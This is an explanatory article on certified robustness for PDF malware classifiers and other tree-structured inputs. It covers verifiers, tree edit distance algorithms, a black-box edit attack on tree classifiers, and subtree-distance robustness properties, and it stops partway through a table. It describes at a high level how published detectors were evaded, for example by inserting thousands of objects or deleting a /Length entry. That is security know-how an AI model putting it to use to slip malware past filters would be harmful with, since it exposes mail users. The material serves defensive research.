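# Certified robustness for documents, trees and other structured inputs

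## What is a robustness certificate, and why do pixel-style guarantees not fit a document?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters and malware detectors are examples. Engineers mostly build classifiers by machine learning, fitting a mathematical function to many labelled examples. The result can be very accurate on new examples and still fail against someone trying to fool it. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a malicious input, leaving the harm intact, until the classifier labels it benign. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration from a stated set changes the classifier's answer. The set of altered inputs is called the robustness region, and the proof covers all of them, including those no attacker has thought of yet.

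Most of the theory grew up around images, but documents are different. PDF (Portable Document Format) files make a good test case because they can carry program code that runs when someone opens them, and because criminals often send them by email. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that published detectors reach about 99% accuracy and mislabel fewer than 0.1% of harmless files, but that trivial edits evade them, such as adding invisible metadata, deleting the field that gives the length of the exploit, or just making the file longer. In the slides for their talk, Chen and colleagues report that they got a malicious file past Gmail's detector by inserting 12,188 objects into the part of the file that holds the pages, and that the file still worked as malware.

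### Certificates, verifiers and robust accuracy

Treat an image $x$ as a list of numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let $F(x)$ be the label that the classifier gives it. The usual guarantee for images is that, for every image $x'$,

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x).$$

The predicted label stays the same when any or all of the pixel values change by up to $\varepsilon$ each. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, for instance, each value may move by up to eight steps on the 255-step scale computers use to store brightness. This region is appealing because a person would see the same picture in $x'$ as in $x$, so the right label is the same for both.

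Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks, state the proof as a minimisation. A network gives each class $c$ a score $f_c(x)$ and outputs the class with the highest score. Take the right class $y$ and a rival $y'$, and find the smallest lead that $y$ has over $y'$ anywhere in the region $R(x)$:

$$m(y') = \min_{x' \in R(x)} \left[ f_y(x') - f_{y'}(x') \right].$$

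If $m(y')$ is above zero for every rival, no input in the region changes the label. Finding the exact minimum is an NP-complete problem, so exact methods do not scale to networks of common size. Most verifiers instead compute a lower bound on $m(y')$, which is easier. If this bound is positive for every rival, the label is certified. A negative bound is inconclusive, since an attack may exist or the bound may be too loose.

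A verifier like this is sound but incomplete. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines these terms using an event to be prevented, here a changed label. A sound verifier never accepts a case in which the event can happen, and a complete verifier never rejects a case in which it cannot. An incomplete verifier can still be used for security, though it will fail to certify some robust inputs, but an unsound verifier can issue certificates that an attacker can break. Some methods accept a small, known chance of error so that they can scale. The main example is randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and returns the most common label.

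Code that implements a sound method can also be unsound. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined networks with a built-in function that certifies each output. They found that earlier, unverified versions of this function were unsound in certain circumstances, and that this could be exploited. Many of these versions also rely on approximations that do not guarantee soundness even in principle. Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote a replacement and proved that the program itself is correct, which has been done for few certifiers.

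Researchers report two figures for a whole test set. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) is the share of inputs for which a verifier proves that the model answers correctly over the entire region. Estimated robust accuracy (ERA) is the share on which the model stays correct under the attacks tried. For a given region, VRA is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy and ERA is an upper bound.

The gap between ERA and VRA can be large. Chen and colleagues retrained a PDF detector on altered malware and then attacked it with insertions below any one branch of the file's structure. ERA was 84.6% and VRA was 0, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between them. When they allowed the same attack to insert material below every branch, ERA rose to 94.7%. True robust accuracy cannot rise this way, because the larger region contains the smaller one, and a file that survives everything in the larger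 region also survives everything in the smaller. As Chen and colleagues observe, the attack had searched badly.

The guarantees described so far are local, meaning that each covers a single input, and a high VRA means only that most files in the test set have one. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* that malware changes over time, so the files a detector meets after release do not follow the distribution of its test set. An attacker may also deliberately start from a file for which the local property fails. Chen's earlier paper had claimed that a VRA of 99% limits any attacker who stays within the region to a success rate of 1%. That is true for starting files like those in the test set, but it need not be true when the attacker chooses the starting file.

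A global guarantee holds for every input whatsoever. One might think of simply demanding the local guarantee everywhere, but this asks too much. If no single allowed change ever alters the label, then no chain of allowed changes alters it either, and since chains of small changes connect every image to every other, the classifier would have to give them all the same label. Useful global properties ask for less. Monotonicity, for one, constrains only the direction of change. If $s(x)$ is the malicious score, monotonicity in feature $j$ means that for all $x$ and $x'$

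$$x_j \le x'_j \ \text{ and }\ x_i = x'_i \ \text{for all } i \ne j \;\Longrightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

If increasing any of a file's features never makes the file look safer to the classifier, an attacker who can only add things to the file gains nothing, though one who can delete things still might.

### The tree inside a PDF file

A PDF file has a header, a body, a cross-reference table that records where each object sits in the file, and a trailer that identifies the root object. The body consists of numbered objects. Most of the objects that matter here are dictionaries, which are unordered sets of key-value pairs. Each key is a name such as /Type, and each value can be any object, including another dictionary. A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, often compressed, that can hold page content or a script. Objects can refer to one another, so "2 0 R" refers to object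 number 2, version 0. A PDF reader starts at the root object and follows the references from there.

Chen and colleagues use a malicious file with four objects as their example. Its tree looks like this:

```
/Root
├── /Type = /Catalog
├── /OpenAction
│   ├── /S = /JavaScript
│   └── /JS  (a stream that contains the exploit)
│       ├── /Filter = /FlateDecode
│       └── /Length = 1573
└── /Pages
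    ├── /Type = /Pages
    ├── /Count = 1
    └── /Kids  (the one page)
        └── /Type = /Page
```

The root has three children. /Root/Type marks the object as the document's catalogue, /Root/Pages leads to a single page, and /Root/OpenAction specifies what the reader program does on opening the file, which here is to run the exploit. The /Length entry gives the size of the exploit's stream. Many PDF readers can decode the stream without a correct length, so a malware author can change the tree by deleting the entry, and the exploit will still work in those readers.

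Strictly speaking, the references form a graph with loops, since a page usually points back to the list of pages through a /Parent key. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) reduce this graph to a tree by breadth-first search, which visits the objects nearest the root first and so finds the shortest path to each. The search doesn't follow references to objects it has already visited. Their program also sorts the keys of every dictionary, because the PDF standard prescribes no order and the same document should always yield the same paths.

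Parsing a file into a tree can fail, because malware authors often damage the file's format while exploiting a particular PDF reader. *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test of several parsers in which each one failed on hundreds of malicious samples. A certificate about trees does not cover a file if the parser extracts the wrong tree or none at all.

### From a file to a list of features

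These classifiers take a fixed-length list of numbers, so someone has to decide which numbers describe a PDF. PDFrate, the detector that Smutz and Stavrou (2012) presented in *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features*, uses 202. It searches the raw bytes for simple patterns and counts, for example, the occurrences of "/Font" or "/JavaScript", the characters in the author field, and the total pixels in all the images. It barely parses the file, which helps when malware is malformed.

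These counts are nearly useless for certification. Chen and colleagues observe that inserting pages from a benign document can raise the page count to the largest integer the program can store, and it changes many other counts too. A region that covers page insertion would have to let all these counts vary almost without limit. It would then include the counts of ordinary long documents, so a classifier that labeled the whole region malicious would also flag many legitimate documents.

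Hidost, Šrndić and Laskov's detector, works from the tree. Each of its features is a structural path, the sequence of names from the root to an object, and the feature is 1 if the path occurs in the file and 0 otherwise. In their data, /OpenAction/JS pointed towards malware, while /Metadata and /Pages/Count pointed towards a harmless file. They found over 9 million distinct paths and kept the 6,087 that occurred in at least 1,000 files. Chen and colleagues ran the same extractor on their own, smaller training set and got 3,514 paths.

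These features are suitable for a proof because repeating a path does not change them. A document with one page and a document with a thousand both contain the path /Root/Pages/Kids, so the feature is 1 for both. Whatever an attacker inserts under /Root/Pages, at most 1,195 of the 3,514 features flip from 0 to 1, and the features for /Root/OpenAction stay unchanged. Under /Root/Metadata, the maximum is four. An analyst can therefore write down the region in advance as a box, with a lower and an upper bound for every feature. For insertions under /Root/Pages, the 1,195 features range from their present value to 1 and all the others stay fixed. Verifiers made for images already accept boxes.

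The bound exists because the features discard information, but this also means they can miss a payload, since a path that isn't on the list has no feature. Šrndić and Laskov (2016), in *Hidost*, describe how an attacker could put a payload at a path containing a long random font name that no training file would have had. Their remedy is to merge paths that mean the same thing, such as /Pages/Kids/Resources and /Pages/Kids/Kids/Resources, and to replace font names with a placeholder. A certificate doesn't help when the features miss a payload, because the classifier may be wrong before anyone alters the file. Liu and colleagues argue that paths and keyword counts are both too shallow for robust training on them to fix the underlying problem.

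### Where the pixel guarantee breaks

The image formula does not work directly on raw files, because it requires $x'$ to have as many coordinates as $x$, and a file with 12,188 extra objects has more. Comparing files of equal length byte by byte would not help either, because changing every byte slightly usually produces a file that no program can open.

On path features the lists do have equal length, but every entry is 0 or 1, so the region can only have two sizes. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, the region contains only $x$, and the guarantee is true but useless. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 or more, the region contains all $2^{3514}$ possible lists, including those of harmless files, and only a classifier that gives every input the same label could satisfy the guarantee.

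Allowing at most $k$ flips does not solve the problem, because the number of flips is a bad measure of the attacker's effort. Inserting pages takes almost no effort, but $k$ would have to be 1,195 to cover it. An attacker who could make any 1,195 flips could also erase /OpenAction with everything below it and add the paths of an ordinary report, and the result might be a harmless file that the classifier should label benign. With $k = 4$, the region covers the insertion of metadata but misses most of what an attacker can do with pages. A limit on flips also allows lists that no file could produce, such as one that contains /Root/Pages/Kids but not /Root/Pages.

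For these reasons Chen and colleagues measure change on the tree by counting the branches directly below the root in which two files differ, so a metadata insertion and a page insertion each count as one. Their regions still include feature lists that correspond to no working malware, which makes a proof harder to get but does not invalidate it. Ideally the region would contain exactly the files that still do harm, but identifying them requires running each file in an isolated environment, which is far too slow during training.

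### Why false alarms decide so much

A larger certified region can raise a classifier's false positive rate, the share of benign files that it calls malicious. Attackers imitate benign files, so a large region contains many feature lists that look benign, and a classifier that learns to call all of them malicious starts to flag real benign files. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to retrain a PDF detector on evasive samples, which raised its false positive rate to as much as 85%.

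Even a low false positive rate can make a detector impractical, because almost every file is benign. Smutz and Stavrou tested PDFrate on 100,000 documents, nearly all from about six days of traffic on a university network, and 297 of them were malicious. At its default setting, the detector caught all 297 with a false positive rate of 0.244%. That produced 243 false alarms, or 45% of all its alarms. (A program that called every file benign would have been 99.7% accurate on the same data.) The table repeats this calculation for other false positive rates, assuming the detector still catches all 297. Chen and colleagues measured false positive rates of 0.07% for their ordinary network, 0.56% for one of their certified models and 2.30% for another.

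| False positive rate | False alarms among 99,703 benign files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 70 | 81% |
| 0.244% | 243 | 55% |
| 0.56% | 558 | 35% |
| 2.30% | 2,293 | 11% |

An analyst who checks the last detector's alarms opens about eight harmless files for every malicious one, and people stop reading alarms that are wrong so often.

Chen and colleagues measured their rates on 2,698 benign files and 3,448 malicious ones, a mix unlike what any mail server receives. A rate of 0.07% is two false alarms among the benign files, and 0.56% is fifteen. The models are probably ranked correctly, but the exact rates, and so the rows of the table, could change a good deal on real traffic.

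## How do you measure how far apart two trees are?

Most robustness regions consist of all the inputs within some distance of a starting point, so a guarantee about trees needs a distance between trees. The standard choice is the tree edit distance, the smallest number of single-node changes that turn one tree into the other. It dates from the late 1970s and is also used outside security, for example to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules. For PDF files, Chen and colleagues instead counted the changed branches below the root. An edit that is small under one measure can be large under the other, so the two suit different attackers.

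### Node edits

*Adversarial Edit Attacks for Tree Data* (Paaßen, 2019) defines a tree as a label followed by a list of smaller trees, $T = a(T_1, \dots, T_m)$. For example, $a(b(c, d), e)$ is a root $a$ with children $b$ and $e$, where $b$ has children $c$ and $d$. The size $|T|$ is the number of nodes, here five. There are three kinds of edit. Relabelling changes the label of one node. Deletion removes one node and moves its children up to the node's parent, so deleting $b$ from the example leaves $a(c, d, e)$. Insertion, the reverse of deletion, adds a new node below an existing one and may move some adjacent children of the existing node under the new one.

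The distance is the number of edits $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$ in the shortest sequence, or script, that turns $x$ into $y$:

$$d(x, y) = \min \{\, n : \delta_n(\cdots \delta_1(x) \cdots) = y \,\}.$$

In a weighted version, each edit has a weight that depends on the labels involved. Here every edit has weight 1 unless stated otherwise.

Each edit changes the size of a tree by at most one, so $d(x,y)$ is at least the difference between $|x|$ and $|y|$. It is at most $|x| + |y|$, because one can delete all of $x$ and then build $y$. The lower bound matters for PDF files, where the easiest attack is to insert material.

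Searching through scripts directly is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. Lecture notes by Augsten (2016), in *Similarity Search*, use an equivalent object, the edit mapping. This is a set $M$ of pairs, each matching a node of $x$ with a node of $y$. No node may appear in two pairs, and the pairs must respect the shape of both trees: if one matched node lies above another in $x$, or to its left, their partners must stand in the same relation in $y$. The unmatched nodes of $x$ are the ones to delete and the unmatched nodes of $y$ are the ones to insert. If $r(M)$ is the number of pairs whose labels differ, then

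$$d(x,y) = \min_M \left[\, |x| + |y| - 2|M| + r(M) \,\right].$$

### The Zhang–Shasha algorithm and its successors

In 1989, Kaizhong Zhang and Dennis Shasha published the algorithm that most later work builds on. It uses dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem, stores the answers and combines them. The small versions compare forests (ordered rows of trees), because deleting a tree's root leaves a forest.

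Let $F$ and $G$ be forests, let $v$ be the root of the last tree in $F$, and let $w$ be the root of the last tree in $G$. Write $F_v$ for the whole tree below and including $v$, $F - v$ for the forest that remains after deleting the node $v$ alone, and $F - F_v$ for the forest without that tree. Then

$$\delta(F,G)=\min\begin{cases}\delta(F-v,\;G)+1\\[2pt] \delta(F,\;G-w)+1\\[2pt] \delta(F_v-v,\;G_w-w)+\delta(F-F_v,\;G-G_w)+[v\neq w]\end{cases}$$

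where $[v \neq w]$ is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. The top line deletes $v$, and the middle line inserts $w$. In the bottom line $v$ and $w$ are partners. Everything below $v$ must then find its partner below $w$, and everything to the left of $v$ must find its partner to the left of $w$, so the problem splits into two smaller ones that do not affect each other. The recursion stops when one forest is empty, and the distance is then the size of the other.

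Run naively, this recursion solves the same pairs of forests over and over. Zhang and Shasha number the nodes so that children come before their parents and fill in tables in that order. They also noticed that the table for one subtree already contains the answers for every node along its left edge, so only the root and the nodes with a left sibling need tables of their own. The cost is

$$O\big(|x|\,|y| \cdot \min(\text{depth}_x, \text{leaves}_x) \cdot \min(\text{depth}_y, \text{leaves}_y)\big).$$

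For two trees of $n$ nodes each, this takes on the order of $n^4$ steps in the worst case, compared with $n^6$ for the original method by Tai, who introduced the distance. Shallow trees take much less time. For example, the 12-node malicious file above can be compared quickly with a variant of 12,000 nodes if the variant is shallow.

Klein later reduced the worst case to $n^3 \log n$, and Demaine and colleagues reduced it to $n^3$. *Tree Edit Distance Cannot be Computed in Strongly Subcubic Time* (Bringmann, Gawrychowski and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to expect no large improvement. If the number of different labels can grow with the size of the trees, an algorithm that takes $O(n^{3-\varepsilon})$ steps for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$ would give a comparable speed-up for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points of a network. Nobody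 has found such a speed-up. With a fixed set of labels, the same algorithm would speed up the search for the heaviest group of $k$ mutually connected points in a network, and nobody has found a comparable speed-up for that problem either.

Four years after the hardness result, *Breaking the Cubic Barrier for (Unweighted) Tree Edit Distance* (2021) gave an algorithm that takes roughly $n^{2.95}$ steps, and others have improved on it since. The two results are consistent because the algorithm needs all edits to have the same weight, while the hardness result concerns weights that can depend on the labels. *Faster Algorithms for Bounded Tree Edit Distance* (2021) gives another algorithm, which takes $O(nk^2 \log n)$ steps if the distance is at most $k$. It is much faster for trees that are nearly the same, but no faster for the file that got past Gmail, because that file gained thousands of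 objects.

### Dictionary keys have no order

All of these algorithms assume that a node's children have a fixed order. This is true of a web page, where the order of the paragraphs matters. In a PDF file, the items of a list, such as the pages, are ordered, but the entries of a dictionary are not.

For unordered trees, an edit mapping does not have to preserve left-to-right order. This extra freedom makes the problem harder because it removes the structure that let the recursion split the problem in two. Computing the unordered distance is NP-hard, as Mori, Takasu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Similar Subtree Search Using Extended Tree Inclusion*, so every known exact algorithm can take impractically long as trees grow. *RWS Diff*, a paper on comparing versions of tree-shaped data, adds that the problem is MAX-SNP hard even for a limited set of node edits. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time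 algorithm can guarantee an answer arbitrarily close to the right one. Akutsu, Fukagawa and colleagues study the distance together with the closely related problem of finding the largest set of nodes that can be matched between two unordered trees while preserving labels and ancestry.

These are worst-case results, but exact methods are also slow in practice, even on fairly small trees. *Improved Methods for Computing Distances between Unordered Trees Using Integer Programming* (2017) reports tests with a limit of 30 seconds per pair, and the first pairs to exceed it had 150 to 200 nodes combined. Many ordinary PDF files have more nodes than that.

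Sorting the keys, as Šrndić and Laskov's feature extractor does, gives each file a single ordered tree, so the ordered algorithms apply, but the distance they compute can be larger than the unordered distance. For example, the children in $a(b(z), y)$ and $a(y, z)$ are already in alphabetical order. If order doesn't count, deleting $b$ turns the first tree into the second, so the distance is 1. If order counts, deleting $b$ leaves $a(z, y)$, whose children are in the wrong order, and the shortest script takes three edits. The sorted distance is never smaller than the unordered distance, because any script that works on the sorted trees also works when order doesn't count. A guarantee for every file within unordered distance $k$ therefore covers every file within sorted distance $k$, but a guarantee for sorted distance $k$ can miss files within unordered distance $k$.

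A certificate requires a description of the whole region, which can be written without computing distances between pairs of files. But the hardness result matters for checking whether a particular attack stayed inside the region, and for unordered tree edit distance that check may be infeasible.

### Editing only leaves, or whole branches

Restricting the edits makes the distance easier to compute. In 1977 Stanley Selkow proposed a version in which one may insert and delete only leaves, so removing an inner node means first removing everything below it. The roots always match each other. Let $A_1, \dots, A_p$ be the subtrees below the root of $x$ and $B_1, \dots, B_q$ those below the root of $y$. The distance is then 1 if the root labels differ and 0 if they agree, plus $D(p,q)$, where

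$$D(i,j)=\min\{\,D(i-1,j)+|A_i|,\;\; D(i,j-1)+|B_j|,\;\; D(i-1,j-1)+d(A_i,B_j)\,\}.$$

The algorithm aligns the children of two nodes from left to right. At each step it deletes a whole subtree, inserts a whole subtree, or compares two subtrees in the same way one level down. This is how edit distance is computed for strings, with subtrees in place of letters. The total time is proportional to $|x|\,|y|$. If the children have no order, the algorithm looks for the pairing of children with the smallest total distance, which is still fast. In a PDF dictionary the pairing is trivial, because no key should occur twice and each entry can only pair with the entry of the same name.

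Selkow's rule also fits PDF files better than free deletion does. Deleting the /OpenAction entry from the root also removes its children, /S and /JS, unless another object refers to them. The children never move up to become entries of the root.

The bottom-up distance has the opposite restriction: two nodes may match only if everything below them matches. In the integer programming tests, it was by far the easiest distance to compute for unordered trees. Every pair was solved within 7 seconds, including pairs with about 850 nodes in total. An intermediate variant first exceeded 30 seconds at 450 to 500 nodes.

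These versions restrict the edits but still count every node, so inserting a thousand pages gives a distance of at least a thousand. *RWS Diff* gives a reason to count edits to whole subtrees instead. Suppose a user moves a folder, and a program has to update a second copy of the file system to match. If the program can only edit single nodes, it has to send every file in the folder again, although the user made one change. Similarly, someone who pastes a long report into a malicious PDF makes one change but inserts many nodes.

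### An attack built on tree edit distance

Tree edit distance has been useful for finding weaknesses in classifiers. Paaßen's attack needs no access to a classifier's inner workings and learns about it only by submitting trees and reading the labels that come back. It starts from a tree $x$ and a target label, and takes as its reference $y$ the nearest tree in the data that the classifier gives that label. The tables of the distance algorithm yield a shortest script from $x$ to $y$, through a step called backtracing. (Paaßen's original write-up of this step contained an error about subtree boundaries, which Paaßen corrected in 2022 to agree with the accompanying program.)

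Applying the whole script produces $y$, which has the target label, so the label must change somewhere along the way. A binary search finds an edit where it changes. The attacker applies the first half of the script and queries the label. If the label is already the target, the search continues in the first half, and otherwise in the second. A script of 200 edits takes about eight queries.

Paaßen describes the result as the shortest part of the script that changes the label. This is guaranteed only if the label then stays changed for the rest of the script. If it flips back and forth, the search finds one of the changes, but not necessarily the first.

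An attack of this kind could succeed trivially by turning $x$ into something close to $y$, so Paaßen counts it as a success only if the altered tree $z$ is closer to $x$ than to any correctly classified tree with a different label. This condition holds for the target class when the search stops before the halfway point. Suppose a shortest script has $n$ edits and the search stops after $j$. Then $z$ is $j$ edits from $x$ and $n - j$ edits from $y$, so it is closer to $x$ exactly when $j < n/2$. Any other tree $y'$ with the target label is at least $n$ edits from $x$, so by the triangle inequality it is at least $n - j$ edits from $z$.

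The baseline makes random edits, doubling their number until the label changes, and then uses binary search to shorten the sequence. Paaßen stopped it after 100 edits.

The tests used four small data sets. MiniPalindrome and Sorting contain 48 and 64 Java programs, and Cystic and Leukemia contain 160 and 442 biomedical trees. The classifiers were five support vector machines, which separate classes using a similarity score between pairs of examples, and two neural networks. Two of the support vector machines derived the score from tree edit distance, one in a linear form and the other in a radial (bell-shaped) form. The other three counted the fragments that two trees share, each with a different definition of a fragment (subtrees, subset trees or partial trees). One neural network, the recursive network, computes a list of numbers for each node from those of its children, working up to the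 root. The other, the tree echo state network, has the same design, but its inner weights are random and only its output layer is trained.

The table gives success rates for four of the seven on the smallest and the largest data set.

| Classifier | MiniPalindrome, random | MiniPalindrome, backtracing | Leukemia, random | Leukemia, backtracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, linear edit-distance score | 9% | 52% | 0% | 27% |
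| Support vector machine, shared subtrees | 86% | 72% | 0% | 21% |
| Recursive network | 72% | 79% | 41% | 24% |
| Tree echo state network | 95% | 71% | 69% | 36% |

On Cystic and Leukemia, random edits never fooled any of the five support vector machines, while backtracing fooled them on 14% to 49% of the trees. Across all the data, backtracing was clearly better against the two support vector machines that used edit distance. Random edits were better against the neural networks and needed smaller changes. On MiniPalindrome, random edits against the tree echo state network produced trees that were, on average, about twelve times closer to the original than to the nearest tree of the new class. The networks evidently change their answers after a few arbitrary edits, so an attack doesn't need to move the tree towards a real example of another class.

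The sets are small, and the rates vary widely across parts of the data (52% plus or minus 15 points for the linear machine on MiniPalindrome). The method also doesn't check that an altered syntax tree is still a program or that an altered molecule could exist. A PDF attacker could not use it unmodified, because an edit script that turns a malicious file into a harmless one may delete the exploit early on.

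This attack provides no certificate. If it finds a wrongly labelled tree five edits from $x$, any valid certificate for $x$ must have a radius below five. A failed search doesn't show that $x$ is robust, because the attack checks only the trees on one path.

### Counting the branches that changed

Chen and colleagues define subtree distance in their slides as the number of different subtrees under the root, and they describe distance one as arbitrary changes in one of those subtrees. Each root subtree hangs from a key of the root object, such as /Pages or /Metadata. Let $x_k$ be the subtree of file $x$ under the key $k$, or nothing if $x$ lacks that key. The definition then becomes

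$$d_{\text{sub}}(x, x') = \#\{\,k : x_k \neq x'_k\,\}.$$

You can compute this by comparing the subtrees key by key, so the lack of order at the root isn't a problem.

The preprint of their paper is less clear. In its prose, the distance comes from taking all the root subtrees that occur in either file and removing those that the two files have in common. The printed formula removes all the subtrees of $x$ instead. If $S(x)$ is the set of root subtrees of $x$, the two versions are

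$$|(S(x) \cup S(x')) \setminus (S(x) \cap S(x'))| \quad\text{and}\quad |(S(x) \cup S(x')) \setminus S(x)|.$$

Neither always agrees with the count of changed keys, as three edits to the example file show.

| Edit | Keys that differ | Version in the prose | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add /Root/Metadata | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the /Length entry inside /Root/OpenAction | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Delete /Root/Pages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

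The prose describes the symmetric difference, which counts a changed subtree twice, once in its old form and once in its new one. The printed formula leaves out deletions of whole subtrees, so a file would be at distance zero from a copy with its exploit deleted. Comparing subtrees by name alone doesn't fix either version, because changes inside an existing subtree would add nothing to the distance.

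The experiments match the count of keys. The classifier's feature list contains paths under 42 root keys. For insertions at distance one, the training data held 288,414 regions for 6,867 malicious files, which is exactly 42 per file, one for each key. In *Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers*, a poster on the same work, Chen, Wang and colleagues note that deletion at distance two allows three choices in the example file, because there are three ways to choose two of its three root subtrees.

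The tree is also a simplified version of a graph, which complicates the distance. A form field on a page usually has two references leading to it, one from the page and one from the document's list of form fields, /Root/AcroForm/Fields. The feature extractor places the field at the end of the shorter path, under /Root/AcroForm. If an attacker deletes /Root/AcroForm, the field stays in the file because the page still refers to it, and it reappears in the tree under /Root/Pages. This single deletion changes two root subtrees, so the definition counts it as distance two, and a guarantee for distance one need not cover it.

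### Which edits are cheap?

We can compare the measures on the example file, counting each key and its value as one node and drawing each additional page as another /Kids node with a /Type entry. The table also counts the paths that an edit adds or removes, whether or not the classifier has a feature for them.

| Edit to the example file | Node edits | Paths gained or lost | Root subtrees changed |
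|---|---|---|---|
| Add /Root/Metadata with two children | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Add 300 bare pages and update /Count | 601 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete /Root/OpenAction and everything below it | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Delete only the node /OpenAction, so that /S and /JS move up | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Add one entry to /Root/Pages, one to /Root/OpenAction, and an empty /Root/Metadata | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding the 300 pages takes 601 edits, 600 to insert new nodes and one to relabel /Count. The new nodes only repeat paths already in the tree. Pages from a real report, with fonts, images and annotations, would add many new paths, up to 1,195 of them on the classifier's list, compared with at most four for a metadata insertion.

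No measure in the table is simply a finer version of another. Deleting the /OpenAction node moves its children up to the root and creates two new keys there, so a single node edit can change three root subtrees. A region of one node edit is therefore not contained in a region of subtree distance one. The reverse containment fails by a much wider margin, because a change to one subtree can involve hundreds of node edits.

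Tree edit distance counts every object an attacker adds, deletes or changes. That is reasonable if a person makes each change by hand, or if each change risks breaking something, as in program code, but not if a script pastes in pages. A guarantee for ten node edits would cover the deletion of a /Length entry and a small metadata insertion, but not the Gmail evasion, which makes more than a thousand times as many edits.

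Measuring distance by the number of changed paths limits how many different paths an attacker can change, but not how often each one is repeated. This removes the problem of long documents, but a single page with unusual contents can still add more to the distance than a thousand plain ones.

Subtree distance counts the parts of the document an attacker changes, however much changes within each part. Deleting the exploit counts as one change, just like pasting in pages, and it produces a harmless file that a classifier with a guarantee at distance one must still call malicious. Tiny changes in different places, like the three in the last row of the table, add up to a larger distance. This is hard to defend as a measure of the attacker's effort, since a program that edits one root entry can edit three. Chen and colleagues also considered the false positive rate, which small subtree distances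 keep low. The unit thus reflects what a classifier can guarantee without too many false positives, as well as what an attacker finds easy.

The definition does not use the classifier's features, so the same guarantee can apply to two detectors with quite different inputs. However, it depends on how the format divides a document at the top level. Everything visible on the pages sits under one key of the root, while minor settings such as /Root/ViewerPreferences have their own keys, so a change to the page content counts the same as a change to one of those settings.

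## Which guarantees can be stated with subtree edits?

Subtree distance one allows any change at all within one root subtree. The guarantees that Chen and colleagues train and measure are narrower, because each allows only insertions or only deletions. There are five, labelled A to E, and each limits the attacker in a different way:

- A: the attacker deletes anything within one root subtree.
- B: the attacker inserts anything within one root subtree.
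- C: the attacker deletes anything within two root subtrees.
- D: the attacker inserts anything within 41 of the 42 root subtrees.
- E: the attacker inserts anything anywhere.

A classifier has one of these properties at a malicious file if it still classifies the file as malicious after any edit of that kind. Deletions can be partial, so if /Root/Metadata has the children /Length and /Type, the attacker may delete either child, both, or the whole subtree. The paper describes property B as inserting a subtree under the root, but its bounds also let the attacker enlarge an existing subtree.

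To write the properties as sets, let $x$ be the file's list of 3,514 features, each 0 or 1, and let $G_j$ be the features whose paths start with root key $j$. For a set $J$ of root keys, define

$$\text{Del}_J(x) = \{x' : x'_i \le x_i \text{ if } i \in G_j \text{ for some } j \in J,\ \ x'_i = x_i \text{ otherwise}\},$$

$$\text{Ins}_J(x) = \{x' : x'_i \ge x_i \text{ if } i \in G_j \text{ for some } j \in J,\ \ x'_i = x_i \text{ otherwise}\}.$$

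Property A covers the union of $\text{Del}_J(x)$ over all sets $J$ of one key, and Property C covers the union over all sets of two. Properties B, D and E cover the corresponding unions of $\text{Ins}_J(x)$ for sets of one, 41 and 42 keys, respectively. Chen and colleagues state on their poster both kinds of property for any distance $k$, so these five are only some of the possible cases.

### Why only malicious files

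The same stability would be undesirable for benign files, because an insertion can turn a benign file into a harmful one. If property B held for a benign report, an attacker could add an /OpenAction entry with an exploit, and the classifier would be certain to call the result benign. Injecting a payload into a benign document is a known attack called reverse mimicry, and Chen and colleagues place it outside all five properties.

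Property E cannot hold for both classes. With enough insertions, an attacker can turn any file's feature list into the list of all ones, so the classifier would have to give that list both labels.

Chen and colleagues contrast E with monotonicity, which constrains the malicious score for all files. E requires only that the malicious files in question stay classified as malicious, and it allows a benign file's score to fall when someone adds features to it. They plan to try insertion properties with a small distance for benign files. For the reason above, such a property could not simply require the label to stay the same.

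### Turning the properties into boxes

Each set $\text{Del}_J(x)$ or $\text{Ins}_J(x)$ fits in a box. Chen and colleagues give each root subtree a block of consecutive positions in the feature list. An insertion box lets the features in the chosen blocks vary from their current values up to 1, as in the earlier /Pages example, and a deletion box lets them vary from 0 up to their current values.

Eight features are enough to show this. Two belong to /Metadata (/Metadata and /Metadata/Length), three to /OpenAction (/OpenAction, /OpenAction/D and /OpenAction/JS), and three to /Pages (/Pages, /Pages/Kids and /Pages/Kids/Resources). The /D entry makes the reader program jump to a certain page when the file opens. The malicious example file has the feature values 00 101 110, with a space between root subtrees.

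| Edit | Lower bounds | Upper bounds | Feature lists in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete within /OpenAction | 00 000 110 | 00 101 110 | 4 |
| Insert within /Pages | 00 101 110 | 00 101 111 | 2 |
| Insert within all but /Pages | 00 101 110 | 11 111 110 | 8 |
| Insert anywhere | 00 101 110 | 11 111 111 | 16 |

On the real list, the box for insertions under /Pages can contain up to $2^{1195}$ feature lists. A verifier works from the box's bounds, so it doesn't enumerate the lists.

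Most of the properties need several boxes. The smallest box that contains all of B's boxes is the one for E, because every feature can rise in at least one of B's boxes. Checking that box would mean proving E, a much stronger property. To prove only B, a verifier has to check B's boxes one at a time, and the file has the property only if every check succeeds.

### Counting the boxes

The malicious files that Chen and colleagues could parse, 6,867 for training and 3,416 for testing, give these numbers of boxes:

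| Property | Boxes per file | Training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one for each root subtree present | 30,655 | 15,672 |
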